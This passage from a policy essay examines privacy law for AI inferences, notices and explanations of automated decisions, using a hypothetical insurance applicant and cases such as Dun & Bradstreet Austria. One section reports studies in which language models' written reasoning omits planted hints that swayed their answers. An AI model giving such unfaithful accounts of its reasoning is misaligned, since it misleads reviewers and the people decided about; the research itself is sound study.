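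Companies can object that this would expose trade secrets. A lender that has discovered a useful predictor would lose its advantage if it had to publish it, and applicants might change their behaviour to improve their scores. The objection is weaker against a justification that only a regulator sees. It also doesn't justify hiding the result from the person concerned. The California opinion draws that line by letting a business protect its algorithm, while not allowing it to withhold an inference merely by calling it a trade secret. (How much of the underlying logic a person may see is a separate dispute.)

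Free expression is a more serious problem, at least in the United States. A journalist who concludes from a minister's absences that the minister is ill has drawn a high-risk inference, and no government should be able to demand a justification before publication. European law can deal with this through its exemptions for journalism. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and it treated creating and sharing information as speech. A company could argue that its model's conclusions deserve the same protection.

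The argument has limits. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave less protection to a false credit report that an agency had sent to five subscribers, because the report was not a matter of public concern. Since 1970, federal law has also let people dispute inaccurate information in their credit files. American courts would therefore be more likely to uphold a right to challenge an inference afterwards than a duty to justify it beforehand. They would be even more likely to uphold a law that restricted only how an inference is used, for instance to refuse someone a job.

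Critics can also ask what "reasonable" means, which is partly a technical question. The illness example shows why a regulator should ask how many flagged people really have the trait, and Zaman and Garimella's results show why it should ask separately for women, older people and each nationality. Statistics can't determine how many mistakes are too many, but the acceptable number could depend on the use. A model that is wrong about one person in four may be accurate enough for choosing a running shoe advertisement but far too inaccurate for refusing someone insurance.

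People disagree about whether data is an *acceptable* basis for a decision, which is a moral question. A relative's illness may predict claims very well, but some people would still consider it unfair to charge Maya for it. Legislatures regularly settle such questions. Germany's 2017 data protection act, for example, barred credit scores based only on a person's address and required the other data to be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, though the Court of Justice later doubted whether the GDPR allowed Germany to make that rule. A general standard of reasonableness would be vague at first, but specific rules like these would make it usable in the areas where most disputes arise.

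The duty to justify inferences has become harder to apply since 2019, when Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote mainly about systems built to produce particular inferences, such as a credit score. A chatbot may draw a dozen conclusions about its user in one reply, and its developer cannot justify each of them beforehand. The duty would work better if it fell on whoever uses an inference for an important decision. An insurer would then have to justify "raised risk" as a reason for a higher price, whichever model produced it.

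### Regulating use instead of types of data

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, would take this idea much further. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues against giving some types of data special protection at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Privacy laws protect listed types of data, such as health data, more strongly than the rest.
2. With modern inference, organisations can derive the listed types from data that isn't on the list.
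3. If the list leaves out such data, it is easy to evade. If it includes everything that could reveal a sensitive fact, it covers nearly all personal data.
4. Lawmakers should therefore regulate according to how organisations use data and what harm or risk results.

Research published since then supports the second step. The third step describes the EU court's position after case C-184/20 quite well. It also describes the position of the Executive Office of the President, whose *Blueprint* counts data as sensitive if someone can use it to infer sensitive facts, with location as one example. A remark about a hook turn might count as sensitive data under such a wide definition.

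In a survey by Chen and colleagues, 60 participants rated a profile assembled from many sources as more invasive than a single inference, but disagreed widely about whether looking up public information is an invasion. They objected more consistently to how someone had used the data than to access to it.

The weakness of Solove's approach is that a law based on harm often applies after the harm, and someone has to notice and prove it. Maya may never learn why her price rose, and her sister may never learn that an insurer holds her diagnosis. A list of protected types works earlier and more simply, because a clerk or software can recognise a clinic letter and stop before sending it. Solove's reference to risk helps, since a regulator can act on a risk before anyone is harmed. But assessing risk takes judgement, and a company that profits from the data will usually make the first assessment.

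Lists are also useful even when incomplete. A clinic letter almost always reveals something about health, while film reviews rarely do, so it makes sense to treat the letter more strictly from the start. Lawmakers could keep strict rules for plainly sensitive data and apply Solove's test to everything else, including most inferences. The insurer would then need a strong reason to hold the clinic letter at all. If it inferred the same illness from Maya's shopping, it would need the kind of justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose before using that inference to raise her price.

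## Telling people that AI is processing their data

Maya can challenge what the insurer's model inferred about her only if she knows a model was involved. The usual way to tell her is a notice to all applicants. A sentence on page nine of a privacy policy and a warning printed beside the price both count as notice, so a law that requires notice may achieve a great deal or almost nothing.

A notice's effect depends on who receives it, when, what it covers and what recipients can do in response. Notices vary most in what they cover. "We use AI to improve our services" leaves out which data the AI uses, what it infers and how that affects the customer. The insurer could cover all of that in one sentence: "A model estimates your risk of illness from your answers, including those about relatives, and a higher estimate raises your price."

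### What six laws require

The GDPR does not require organisations to mention AI as such. Under Article 13, an organisation collecting data from someone must tell them at the time who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive it, among other things. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets the data from another source must also name that source and the categories of data, normally within a month. Both articles require the organisation to disclose solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, with meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. Inferences fit awkwardly under either article, because the insurer drew its conclusion about Maya itself rather than getting it from her or anyone else.

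Under Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. This duty applies even if an officer signs the decision. The article doesn't specify when to tell people, and it requires the organisation to disclose only that the system is used. A recital adds that the organisation should also disclose the system's purpose and the type of decision. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

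California requires the most informative notice of the six. According to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a business must explain the technology's specific purpose, the categories of personal information that could affect the output, the intended outputs, how much humans are involved and what rights the consumer has. The notice must be prominent and in plain language, but the business can combine it with the notice it already gives when it collects data, where fewer people may see it.

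Australia's rule, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, covers more decisions but informs people less effectively. It applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The rule would probably cover a bank whose officer relies heavily on a score. But the bank only has to describe the kinds of decisions and information involved in its privacy policy. It doesn't have to contact the applicant, and the rule gives her no new right to object or to ask for a human.

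The remaining two laws come from New York. The state law covers only personalised pricing, and the city law covers only hiring.

| Law | Who receives the notice | When | What it covers | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | People whose data an organisation collects or obtains | At collection, or normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere | Purposes and recipients; the logic and consequences of solely automated decisions | Ask for access, object, or seek human review of some decisions |
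| AI Act, Article 26(11) | People subject to a listed high-risk system | Not specified | That the system is in use | Ask for an explanation of some decisions |
| California's rules | Consumers facing a significant decision | Before use | Purpose, data, outputs, human role and rights | Opt out or appeal, with exceptions |
| Australia's privacy law | Anyone who opens the privacy policy | At any time | Kinds of decisions and data | Nothing new |
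| New York State's pricing law | Shoppers who see a personalised price | With the price | That an algorithm used personal data | Shop elsewhere |
| New York City's hiring law | Candidates and employees who live in the city | At least ten business days before use | That the employer uses a tool, and which qualities it assesses | Ask for another process, which the employer may refuse |

Maya would not learn from any of these notices what the insurer's model had inferred about *her*. A general notice can at best prompt her to ask, so its value depends heavily on the last column.

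### The EU's proposed exemption

The Digital Omnibus would let some organisations skip the Article 13 notice. The Commission proposed this for clear and limited relationships in which the organisation's activity is not "data-intensive" and it can reasonably assume that people already know who it is and why it has their data. Member states narrowed the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from 11 June, explains that an organisation would have to meet every condition on a list. In the draft mandate that the Council of the EU produced later that month, the conditions exclude:

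- processing that is likely to pose a high risk;
- complex processing, large amounts of data, and special categories such as health data;
- passing the data to other recipients or sending it outside the EU;
- solely automated decisions under Article 22.

The draft gives sports clubs as an example of who might benefit, if they use members' data only to manage memberships, communicate with members and organise activities. It excludes employment and dealings with public authorities. People could still ask for their data under the right of access, and an organisation that wanted to use the data for a new purpose would still have to tell them.

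Maya's insurer would fail several of these conditions, so the exemption looks harmless in cases like hers. Small organisations that use AI tools are harder to classify. A tennis club's members know the club and why it has their addresses, but they may not know that the secretary pastes their emails into a chatbot. The GDPR defines "recipient" broadly enough to include a company that only provides a service, so the club would probably lose the exemption by using the chatbot. But on that reading, it would also lose the exemption by storing its membership list with an ordinary cloud provider, as most clubs presumably do. So regulators may have to choose between an exemption that helps hardly anyone and one that lets some AI use go undisclosed.

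EDRi opposes any change. If negotiators keep the exemption, EDRi wants it limited to people who "demonstrably" have the information already, and wants the organisation to have to prove that it meets the conditions. That would be a sensible safeguard, because an organisation that may reasonably assume its customers know its name and purpose can still have no grounds for assuming they know about its software.

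### A label beside the price

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires sellers to put one sentence beside a price they have personalised: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The label is well timed, because the shopper sees it just before she decides whether to pay. But she doesn't learn which data the seller used, or whether she is paying more or less than other people. The same label could appear beside a discount for a loyal customer or a surcharge for a desperate one. The act exempts insurers, so Maya would not see the label.

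The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the act took effect, arguing that the state was violating free speech by forcing sellers to display a misleading and ominous message. A federal judge, Jed Rakoff, dismissed the case in October 2025. US courts give governments more freedom to make businesses state plain facts about their own products than to compel other kinds of speech, and Rakoff considered the label factual and uncontroversial. The federation had a point that the label may mislead shoppers, since many will probably assume that a personalised price is a higher one. Requiring sellers to show their standard price as well would address that better than removing the label.

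A later ruling gives opponents of disclosure laws another argument. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan struck down a New York City law that made food delivery companies give restaurants their customers' names, contact details and orders. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the court found that this was compelled speech because the companies had to disclose information about their customers, not simply about their services. The pricing label seems less vulnerable to this argument because it describes how the seller set its own price. A duty to list the inferences behind a price would be harder to classify, because the inferences are information about a customer but the company would be giving them to that same customer.

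Further challenges are likely. In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Devlin (2026) sees another decision from the federal trial court in Manhattan as a sign that laws on personalised pricing will have to pass a free speech test.

Legislators in New York have begun to move from labels to bans. In June 2026 a state bill to prohibit individualised prices for certain products and services was on its way to the governor, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. The city council overwhelmingly approved its own ban in November (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). Unlike a label, a ban can help a shopper who can't find a seller who treats her differently, but it also removes personalised discounts that some shoppers would have liked.

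### New York City's silent employers

The best evidence on whether organisations give required notices comes from New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must notify the candidates, have an independent auditor check the tool for bias, and publish a summary of the results.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices (from about 3%).

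The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use them but have decided that the law doesn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid giving notice by maintaining that a person makes the decision, much as a lender can avoid Article 22. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

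Employers also have a reason to say nothing when they are unsure whether they must disclose. An audit showing that a tool selects fewer women could help a rejected candidate sue, whereas the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

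Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are poor evidence that employers are complying, since candidates who get no notice probably don't know that software screened them. A better rule would require every large employer to state whether it uses a screening tool. Anyone could then see which employers hadn't answered, although checking whether a "no" was true would still take an inspection.

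### How people react to disclosure

Applicants who do receive a notice may behave differently because of it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed an AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, because they assumed an AI would value analysis more. If that assumption is wrong, an honest candidate for a nursing job may hide qualities the employer wants.

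This is a reason to give fuller notices, not to keep the use of AI secret. A candidate who learns only that AI is being used has to guess which qualities score well. New York City's law requires the employer to name the qualities that its tool assesses, so candidates at least know what those are. Candidates might tailor their answers to the notice, as employers may fear, but they already do that with human interviewers, and "this tool assesses patience and written English" doesn't reveal much.

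Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the person who used it, as Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in the 13 experiments they report in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In one experiment, students had less trust in a professor who disclosed using AI for grading. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

Whether an employer benefits from disclosing its screening tool therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose it would lose 5% of its applicants by disclosing the tool, and 15% if a newspaper revealed it. An employer that stays silent would then lose fewer applicants on average, unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. With enforcement like New York City's, the chance is probably far below that. A voluntary notice rule would put honest employers at a disadvantage, as does a mandatory rule that nobody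 enforces.

People can notice a disclosure, believe it and carry on as before. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, and told some of them that an AI had written the messages. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much the messages changed their views. This may not apply to disclosures on insurance forms, for example, because a reader can agree with a good political argument whoever wrote it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that knowing AI is involved protects people from its effects.

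These experiments mostly measured reactions to short statements that participants could hardly miss, so their results apply better to the label beside a price than to Australia's additions to privacy policies.

### Who reads notices

Critics of notice laws argue that nobody reads the notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by inviting 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken around half an hour to read. The terms of service included a clause giving up the user's first-born child as payment, and 98% missed it.

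Onur Alp Soner, who runs an analytics company, argues more broadly in *AI, user data and the asymmetry of understanding* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) that companies should carry the main responsibility because they choose the defaults and the data flows, and that settings and notices mostly shift that responsibility onto users. He offers no new evidence, but the studies of reading support his argument.

Defenders of notices reply that customers don't need to read them if somebody else does. In one version of this reply, that somebody is a minority of careful shoppers whom sellers don't want to lose. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen examined this version in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), using records of how people browsed the sites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, which is almost certainly too few for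 a seller to care about.

The case for privacy notices is stronger when the readers are professionals. In August 2023, technology writers noticed that the terms of the video service Zoom appeared to let it train AI on customers' calls. After several days of public anger, Zoom changed the terms to rule this out. Regulators can use a notice as evidence that a company deceived its customers by doing something other than what it published. Competitors read notices too, at least where the law lets them sue. The *Lindenapotheke* case, in which the EU court treated online medicine orders as health data, began when a rival pharmacist sued the seller for handling such data without proper consent.

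Customers need a sentence or two while they can still act on it, whereas experts and journalists need a detailed public description, kept in one place along with its earlier versions. Australia's rule is useful to this second group because a journalist could compare the policies of every large bank in an afternoon. But these readers can only work with what an organisation publishes, and they will rarely look at a small landlord or a local clinic. They also cannot help an applicant who needed to know about the software before she answered its questions.

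### An agent that cannot say what it will need

All of these laws are written for organisations that know in advance what they will do with the data. What Maya's agent would do wasn't known in advance, so a truthful notice beforehand would have had to be something like "I may read anything in your inbox and send it to any company that seems relevant", which is too broad to help her decide anything.

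Standing limits partly solve the problem, because the supplier can tell people what the agent will not do. "It searches only messages from insurers and sends forms to at most eight companies" is a useful notice even though nobody yet knows which eight. The supplier can't truthfully give such a notice unless the limits are enforced.

A log can supply the rest afterwards, and on some points it is better than any advance notice. A privacy policy lists categories of recipients that *may* receive data, while a log shows which insurers received Maya's diagnosis, so she knows whom to ask for access or erasure. But a log can't replace a request for approval, because Maya sees it too late to refuse.

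Logs also tend to omit inferences. A record of tool calls would show that the agent opened a pharmacy receipt, but not that it concluded Maya was pregnant. That conclusion exists only in the text the model produces while it works. But recording every guess would create a long list of sensitive and often false statements about her. A reasonable compromise would be to record an inference when the agent saves it to memory, sends it to someone or uses it to choose between options.

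Few users will read 120 log entries, but an accurate summary after the task solves that problem. If the model writes the summary from memory, it may leave out whatever it misinterpreted during the task. The app could instead compile the important facts from the record of tool calls and let the model write only the connecting text. Maya's summary would need only three lines: the agent read 14 messages, sent her diagnosis to eight insurers, and sent a fact about her sister's health to the same eight. She would most want to see the last line, preferably in time to call her sister before the insurers act on it.

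### People who deal with someone else's agent

Maya's sister will never see that summary. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required suppliers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If Maya's agent telephoned a clinic, the receptionist would have to know that the caller was an AI. The rule does not cover the sister, because the agent only read her email and did not interact with her.

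In August 2025 a Californian named Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, whose software joins video calls and transcribes them. Brewer, who had no account with the company, alleged that it had recorded him on a call without his consent and used such recordings to train its models. People on a call can at least see an unfamiliar name on the screen, but someone who sends an email cannot tell whether a person or an agent will open it.

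As the law stands, the insurer is the party most clearly obliged to tell Maya's sister, because Article 14 applies when it obtains her health data from someone else. But it probably has no address for her, and Article 14 makes an exception where informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Insurers often ask applicants instead to pass the privacy notice on to any relatives they mention. Here the request would have appeared on a form that an agent filled in, so Maya may never have seen it.

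Technical markers could solve part of this problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers showing that an AI system is acting and, where appropriate, who is behind it. An insurer that recognised an agent could hold back the questions about relatives until Maya answered them herself. This would bring Maya back into the process, but her sister would still depend on Maya or the insurer to tell her.

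The agent is better placed than either, because it has the sister's email address and the information it sent. It could draft a short message for Maya to send, telling her sister what the insurers received and how to ask them to erase it. It shouldn't send the message unasked, since that would reveal to the sister that Maya is looking for insurance and perhaps why. Organisations can inform people more easily. An employer whose agents read incoming mail can say so on its contact page and at the foot of every message, so that people know before they reply.

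## Explaining a particular inference or decision

Even with a good notice, Maya wouldn't know why the insurer's estimate of her health risk was high. She needs an explanation of her case, but some kinds of explanation would still leave her unable to challenge anything.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with this formula and refuses anyone who scores below 300:

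score = 300 + (4 × years at address) + (0.01 × monthly income in euros) − (60 × missed payments)

One applicant has lived at her address for two years, earns €2,000 a month and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 8 + 20 − 60 = 268, so the lender refuses her. The lender could describe its model in general, list the factors behind her score, or tell her what would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

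| Kind of explanation | What the lender might write | What the applicant learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | "We consider your time at your address, your income and your payment history" | Which kinds of data count | Her own data, her score and what decided it |
| Factors behind one result | "Address +8, income +20, missed payment −60" | That the missed payment cost her the most | How close she came, unless the lender adds the threshold |
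| Counterfactual | "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 328 and passed" | That the missed payment made the difference | Other ways to pass, and whether the formula is fair |

The general description helps her least, because an applicant with a perfect record would get the same text. But a journalist or regulator would want it, because it shows that the lender rewards people for staying at one address. That may disadvantage young people and recent immigrants, who have had less time to live at one address. Nobody would notice this problem from a letter about one missed payment.

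A list of factors depends on what the lender compares her with. The points in the table count from zero, so her two years at the address helped her. Suppose the average applicant has been at the same address for six years, earns €3,000 and has never missed a payment, which gives a score of 354. Compared with that person, she lost 16 points for her address, 10 for her income and 60 for the missed payment. Both lists are correct, but her address counts for her in the first and against her in the second. The lists are also less exact for more complicated models, because a missed payment may matter more for one applicant than for another, and software can only estimate each factor's share.

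Counterfactuals give the lender even more choice about which explanation to offer. The applicant was 32 points short, and ten years at her address would have given her exactly 300. So would an income of €5,200 a month, or many combinations of changes. "You would have qualified after ten years at your address" is true but useless to someone who needs a loan this month. It also draws her attention away from the missed payment, which might be her bank's mistake.

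The best counterfactual depends on what she wants to do. To contest the refusal, she needs to know which recorded fact, if wrong, would reverse it. To apply again, she needs to know what she can realistically change. A short letter could serve both purposes by giving her the three facts the lender used, the points for each, the threshold, and one or two changes that would have got her approved.

### The €10 phone contract

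The leading EU judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling was final, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce it, deciding that the company had done enough even though it had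 told CK nothing more since the ruling.

CK challenged the council, and the court in Vienna found that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed very good credit standing, even though the company's actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court concluded that she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

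The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them works and of its result. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" means a concise, intelligible description of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining this. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because few people could follow them.

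The court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. But a lender would be unwise to send the refused applicant only a sentence about her missed payment, since she would not learn that the lender had also used her address and income.

The word "actually" may matter most, because a company might be tempted to explain a simplified model instead of the real one. If the Vienna court confirms that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet will have to explain why.

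The court also repeated an earlier ruling that Article 14, one of the GDPR's articles on notice, covers data a company generates itself, including inferences. Maya's insurer therefore has to tell her that it produces such estimates, and she can use her right of access to ask for the ones about her.

### When a person makes the final decision

The right that CK relied on is guaranteed only for solely automated decisions. Since SCHUFA, these include scores that a lender draws on strongly, but the right is not guaranteed if a loan officer has real influence over the result. The applicant can then still ask for her data, but perhaps not for the reasoning behind the decision.

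Article 86 of the AI Act should fill much of this gap. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring and health insurance pricing. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Like the act's other rules for these systems, Article 86 probably won't help anyone before December 2027.

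Describing the AI's role also means describing what the human did. A bank that replies "the score was 268, and our officer saw no reason to depart from it" reveals how little the officer contributed. That would give the applicant some of the evidence that the court found missing in the Uber drivers' case.

California's new rules will give people a similar right. According to the National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025), a business must explain on request why it used the technology, the logic involved, which key inputs influenced the decision and how they applied to that person. It must also explain how the output was used in the final decision and whether a human took part. This explanation is closest to a list of factors. An earlier draft also required the advance notice to include the logic, but under the final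 rules businesses must explain it only to people who ask.

The Californian right has the same gap as the GDPR, because it does not apply when a business's staff are sufficiently involved in the decision. Businesses may also leave out trade secrets and details that would compromise security or fraud prevention, as long as the rest still lets the person understand how the technology affected them. The business itself decides what it can leave out, at least at first, whereas in the EU a regulator or court has to decide.

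### Reasons written by a language model

The lender can calculate an exact explanation from its formula. If a language model instead reads the application and recommends refusal, it can also write a fluent paragraph of reasons. But that paragraph is more model output, and it may not match what produced the recommendation. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" when it does match.

They usually test this by planting a hint:

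1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint probably influenced it there.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested seven types of cue. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used other cues and found lower average rates, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

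Newer models do better on some hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models from several developers and averaged each model's scores across five types of hint. The averages ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The older DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.6%, so the improvement since then looks modest. But weighting each type of hint by how often it changed an answer raises the best model's figure to 89.9%, so a developer could truthfully report either 74.6% or 89.9%.

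DeepSeek-R1 has now scored 59%, 39% and 67% in three studies. These scores depend on the hints and on who judges the reasoning, so none of them is a fixed property of the model. In *Lie to Me*, the judge was another language model.

The differences between hints matter more for decisions about people. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints about how a grader would mark the answer, but only 24.2% of those that invited it to agree with someone. Nearly all the models acknowledged hints to stay consistent least often, with an average of 34.2%. If a bank manager adds "I'd lean towards refusing" to an applicant's file, a model influenced by that note may well leave it out of its reasons.

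*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses experiments with three fairly small models to argue that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of the test, because a text may omit one influence and still describe steps that led to the answer. But that doesn't help a refused applicant much. If the lender's letter discusses her address and income but omits the missed payment, every sentence may be true and she still can't contest the decision.

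People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices, so it would be unfair to hold only machines to this standard. But a lender can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a loan officer. It can resubmit an application with one fact changed and compare the decisions. Because a language model's answers vary, the lender would have to run each version many times. If the model refuses the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the missed payment and in two of 20 without it, the lender has good evidence for a counterfactual explanation, whatever reasons the model wrote. The same method would show whether changing the applicant's surname makes a difference.

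This method finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and a file with one fact changed may be unrealistic. It is safer to have the language model extract the three facts from the applicant's documents and let the formula make the decision. The lender can then explain the result exactly, and the applicant can check whether the model misread a bank statement. But the formula ignores anything that doesn't fit its fields, such as a letter explaining that she missed the payment while in hospital. A human reviewer could consider that letter.

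For solely automated decisions in the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires companies to explain the procedure actually applied, even if it is complex. A model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of that procedure. A company with no better evidence can't meet its duty to explain, and probably shouldn't let the model make the decision alone. An unfaithful explanation is also a risk when a human checks the decision, because a plausible reason can make the reviewer less likely to spot a mistake.

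### Secrets, gaming and other people's data

Lenders have some reason to worry that explanations will expose their trade secrets. If a lender used a formula with only four numbers and gave every applicant an exact score, four applicants with sufficiently different circumstances could compare letters and work out all four. A model with thousands of variables would be much harder to reconstruct, and a lender with a simple one could round its scores or report only the largest factors. A competitor that copied the formula would still lack the loan records needed to keep it up to date.

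If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, EU law requires it to give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian law under which trade secrets generally prevailed over access, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case.

This seems the right principle, because somebody independent can check both the secret and whether the explanation is true. Its weakness is delay. More than five years passed between CK's final victory in Austria and the Court of Justice's answer, and the court in Vienna then still had to decide what she should receive. Few people would fight that long over a €10 phone contract, so a company that claims secrecy may win by waiting. A deadline for handing the disputed information to the regulator would help.

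Another worry is that applicants will game the system once they understand it. Some changes in behaviour are what the lender wants, such as paying on time. Others are fraud, such as inventing a higher income, which the lender can catch by asking for payslips. The harder case is a change that improves the score without making the person more likely to repay, such as keeping her parents' address on file after moving out to avoid losing points. A lender whose formula is that easy to game needs a better factor, since brokers and persistent applicants may discover the trick even if the lender doesn't explain the score.

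The gaming objection is strongest in fraud detection, where a rule may stop working as soon as fraudsters know it. California has an exception for fraud prevention for this reason. But Uber's drivers lost their accounts because of alleged fraud, so a broad exception would deny an explanation to people who badly need one. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the accusation and keep the detection rule secret. If Uber tells a driver which trips looked suspicious, she can explain that a road was closed, but she won't learn how many detours trigger an alert.

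Explanations can also reveal facts about other people. The scores that the Vienna expert wanted CK to see could have included other people's, so the Court of Justice applied the same solution as for trade secrets, in which the regulator or court sees the information first. The problem is harder within families. Suppose Maya's brother applies to the same insurer, which connects him to the record of their sister's illness and charges him more. A full explanation would tell him about an illness that she may have kept from him. The insurer could tell him only that it used health information about a relative from someone else's application, which would give him enough information to object. The insurer would have avoided the problem if it hadn't used one person's illness to set another person's price.

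### What drivers have learned by asking

Workers on ride-hailing and delivery platforms have made some of the most effective use of the right of access. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about the systems that matched them with passengers, set prices and handled ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to disclose some of this information. In the first case in which an Italian court recognised a platform worker as an employee, the worker used information from an access request as evidence.

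A driver's file can show what she earned on each trip, but not whether the software offered better trips to other drivers. Workers therefore gain more by pooling their data. Szymczak, Thil and Trillo Párraga (2025) used workers' requests in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain to study what data the platforms collect, as part of a project on recovering such data for collective bargaining.

The Digital Omnibus could make these uses harder. The GDPR already lets a company charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission proposed to count a request as excessive if someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The accompanying recital would also have treated overly broad requests as excessive and made it easier for companies to prove that a request was excessive.

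In Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), René Mahieu calls the wording ambiguous because it might forbid only abuse, or it might treat any purpose other than data protection as abuse. The second reading would reverse a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a patient could have a copy of her medical records whatever her reason. Mahieu also points out that companies can't know people's motives, and that people could simply claim an interest in data protection. The proposed limit on broad requests seems worse, because a driver who doesn't know what Uber holds can't name the file she needs.

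Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposal to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports their conclusion that platforms would have had more grounds to resist, for instance by arguing that a worker was really gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The researchers work for a trade union body, and nobody can know how a court would have ruled. But Uber could plainly have made that argument, and a dispute about motive could delay a driver's access to her data by months.

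Some requests are abusive, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) illustrates. A man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly signed up with companies, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 in compensation from the optician.

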